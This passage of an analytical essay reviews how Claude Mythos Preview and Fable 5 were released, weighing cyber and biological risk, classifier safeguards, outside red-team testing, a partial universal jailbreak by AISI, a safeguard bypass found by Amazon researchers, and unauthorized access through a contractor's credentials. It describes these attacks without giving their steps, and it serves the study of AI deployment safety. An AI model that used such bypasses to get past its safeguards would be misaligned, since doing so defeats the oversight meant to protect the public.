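This quick change deserves some suspicion. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) notes that the expansion came a day after the company disclosed that it had filed for a possible public share sale. A reviewer should record this financial interest under "who gains", although nothing published shows that it affected the decision.

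There is also a more ordinary explanation. Much of the work on the safeguards must have existed on 2 June, because Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch and outside testers had already spent over 1,000 hours attacking them. Anthropic also accepted less precise safeguards. On 2 June it said that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge, and the ones it launched were strong but often blocked harmless requests. According to its system card for the June models, Anthropic put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner. A representative told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to make the model generally available safely "as soon as we could".

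Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, as do their later 5.1 versions. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass these to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards against hacking.

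| Entry | 7 April | 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against hacking | Not ready for general release | In place, but they block some harmless requests |
| Repairs | Under 1% of the flaws found | 75 of 530 serious flaws reported to open-source projects, as of 22 May |
| Organisations with restricted access | Over 50 | About 200 |
| Risk from novel chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low, but higher than for any previous model |

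Defenders' head start had barely begun to produce results in open-source software, so it could not justify a general release. If Anthropic had released the June model without safeguards, the April argument against release would have applied almost unchanged.

The safeguards changed the result. Defenders and attackers who ask Fable 5 for help with hacking both get roughly what Opus 4.8 could already provide. The benefit of public release is the $1 billion a month from other work, and the harm is $4 billion multiplied by the share of misuse that gets past the safeguards. Release breaks even if the safeguards stop three-quarters of the misuse.

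The tests suggest that they stop much more. In one outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with no single-message requests for help with cyberattacks. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short trial. The release was therefore justified as far as hacking was concerned. Criminals with money at stake may be more persistent than testers, but they would have to succeed very often to change that conclusion.

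The case on biology was weaker. In one exercise, teams with access to the model designed ways to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. Anthropic took this as its strongest sign that the model could replace scarce expertise, an ability that might also help someone make a novel weapon. Fable 5 passes most questions about biology to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic thought a determined state might have a significant chance of getting the abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

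Refusing to release Fable 5 would not have removed the risk of theft, because the weights would still have been on Anthropic's servers. However, the company left a fuller discussion of the remaining biological risk to a later Risk Report. A panel could reasonably have approved Fable 5 in June on condition that Anthropic published that discussion first.

### What happened afterwards

Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A small group in a private online forum used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed where to find the model using information hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. When Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, the group was still using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic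 said it had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

The April form included leaks like this one but probably put them in the wrong column. It listed them as a harm of sharing the model with partners, but this leak came through a contractor, who might have had access even if Anthropic had kept the model for internal use. The form should therefore have listed the expected harm from a leak under internal use as well, which would have made restricted release look slightly better by comparison. The absence of known damage is weak evidence that the access controls were adequate, because they had failed and the people who got in happened not to want to attack anyone.

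Later tests mostly supported the April estimate of the model's skill. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. It also took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows that the model is a danger to small, poorly protected organisations, but not whether it could defeat a well-defended bank.

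Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about 15 sets of tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that the model is better than others at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of releasing details. Both could be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that the model's skill at writing exploits was a primary reason for the restriction.

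If Schneier is right, defenders could have got much of their benefit from models that were already public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives this some support. In three weeks, companies used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. But Mythos Preview provided an extra benefit in at least one case. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over 10 times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Opus 4.6.

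Fixing flaws turned out to be much slower than finding them. The partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but the Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 confirmed repairs among the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 22 May. Some of those projects' maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The count is early and may miss unannounced repairs, but it makes the column with halved gains look more realistic than the first estimate. Restricted release comes out ahead in that column too.

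The assumption about rivals proved fairly accurate. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking skills as Critical on 1 September, just under five months after the April decision.

On 12 June, within three days of Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards and got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested weaker models, all of them could produce the same exploit, so the bypass seems to have given attackers little that they could not already get.

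Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at a US government testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The withdrawal deprived the public of Fable 5 for 19 days and defenders of Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that a narrow bypass was not enough reason to recall a product.

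Neither Anthropic nor the government already had a rule for deciding which bypasses were serious. Anthropic later proposed scoring them by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. If a review on 9 June had included such a scale under "what would change the verdict", the company and the government could have argued about a score.

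Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic on many other points, but he thinks its decisions about which models to release and when seem good, given what it knew at the time. The evidence from April and June mostly supports this view, though doubts remain, mainly about biology.

### What the form added, and what it could not settle

The structured review reached the same verdict as Anthropic did in April, but using it would have changed what Anthropic had to write down. Unlike the company's February Risk Report, the review form covers the benefits of this particular model under each option and the harm from hacking. It also shows that the partners contribute mainly by repairing flaws, so Anthropic could have promised in April to expand, change or end the programme depending on how many flaws they repaired.

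No form would have let the panel predict how much damage attackers would do or decide who should get the model first. Anthropic gave early access to organisations whose software many people use, which probably protects the most people per partner. A small hospital that runs its own old software gets no direct help, although it may be less able to survive an attack than Microsoft is. Adding up the benefits in dollars does not show whether the hospital should have had to wait for access. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, and by October it had opened three tiers of access for which security teams could apply.

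The form's result also depends on who fills it in. If someone at Anthropic had wanted a general release in April and entered $1.5 billion a month for damage by attackers instead of $4 billion, the form would have shown a net benefit of $12 billion for general release and about $9 billion for restricted release. Nobody could have proved the $1.5 billion figure wrong, and the Responsible Scaling Policy would have allowed the release.
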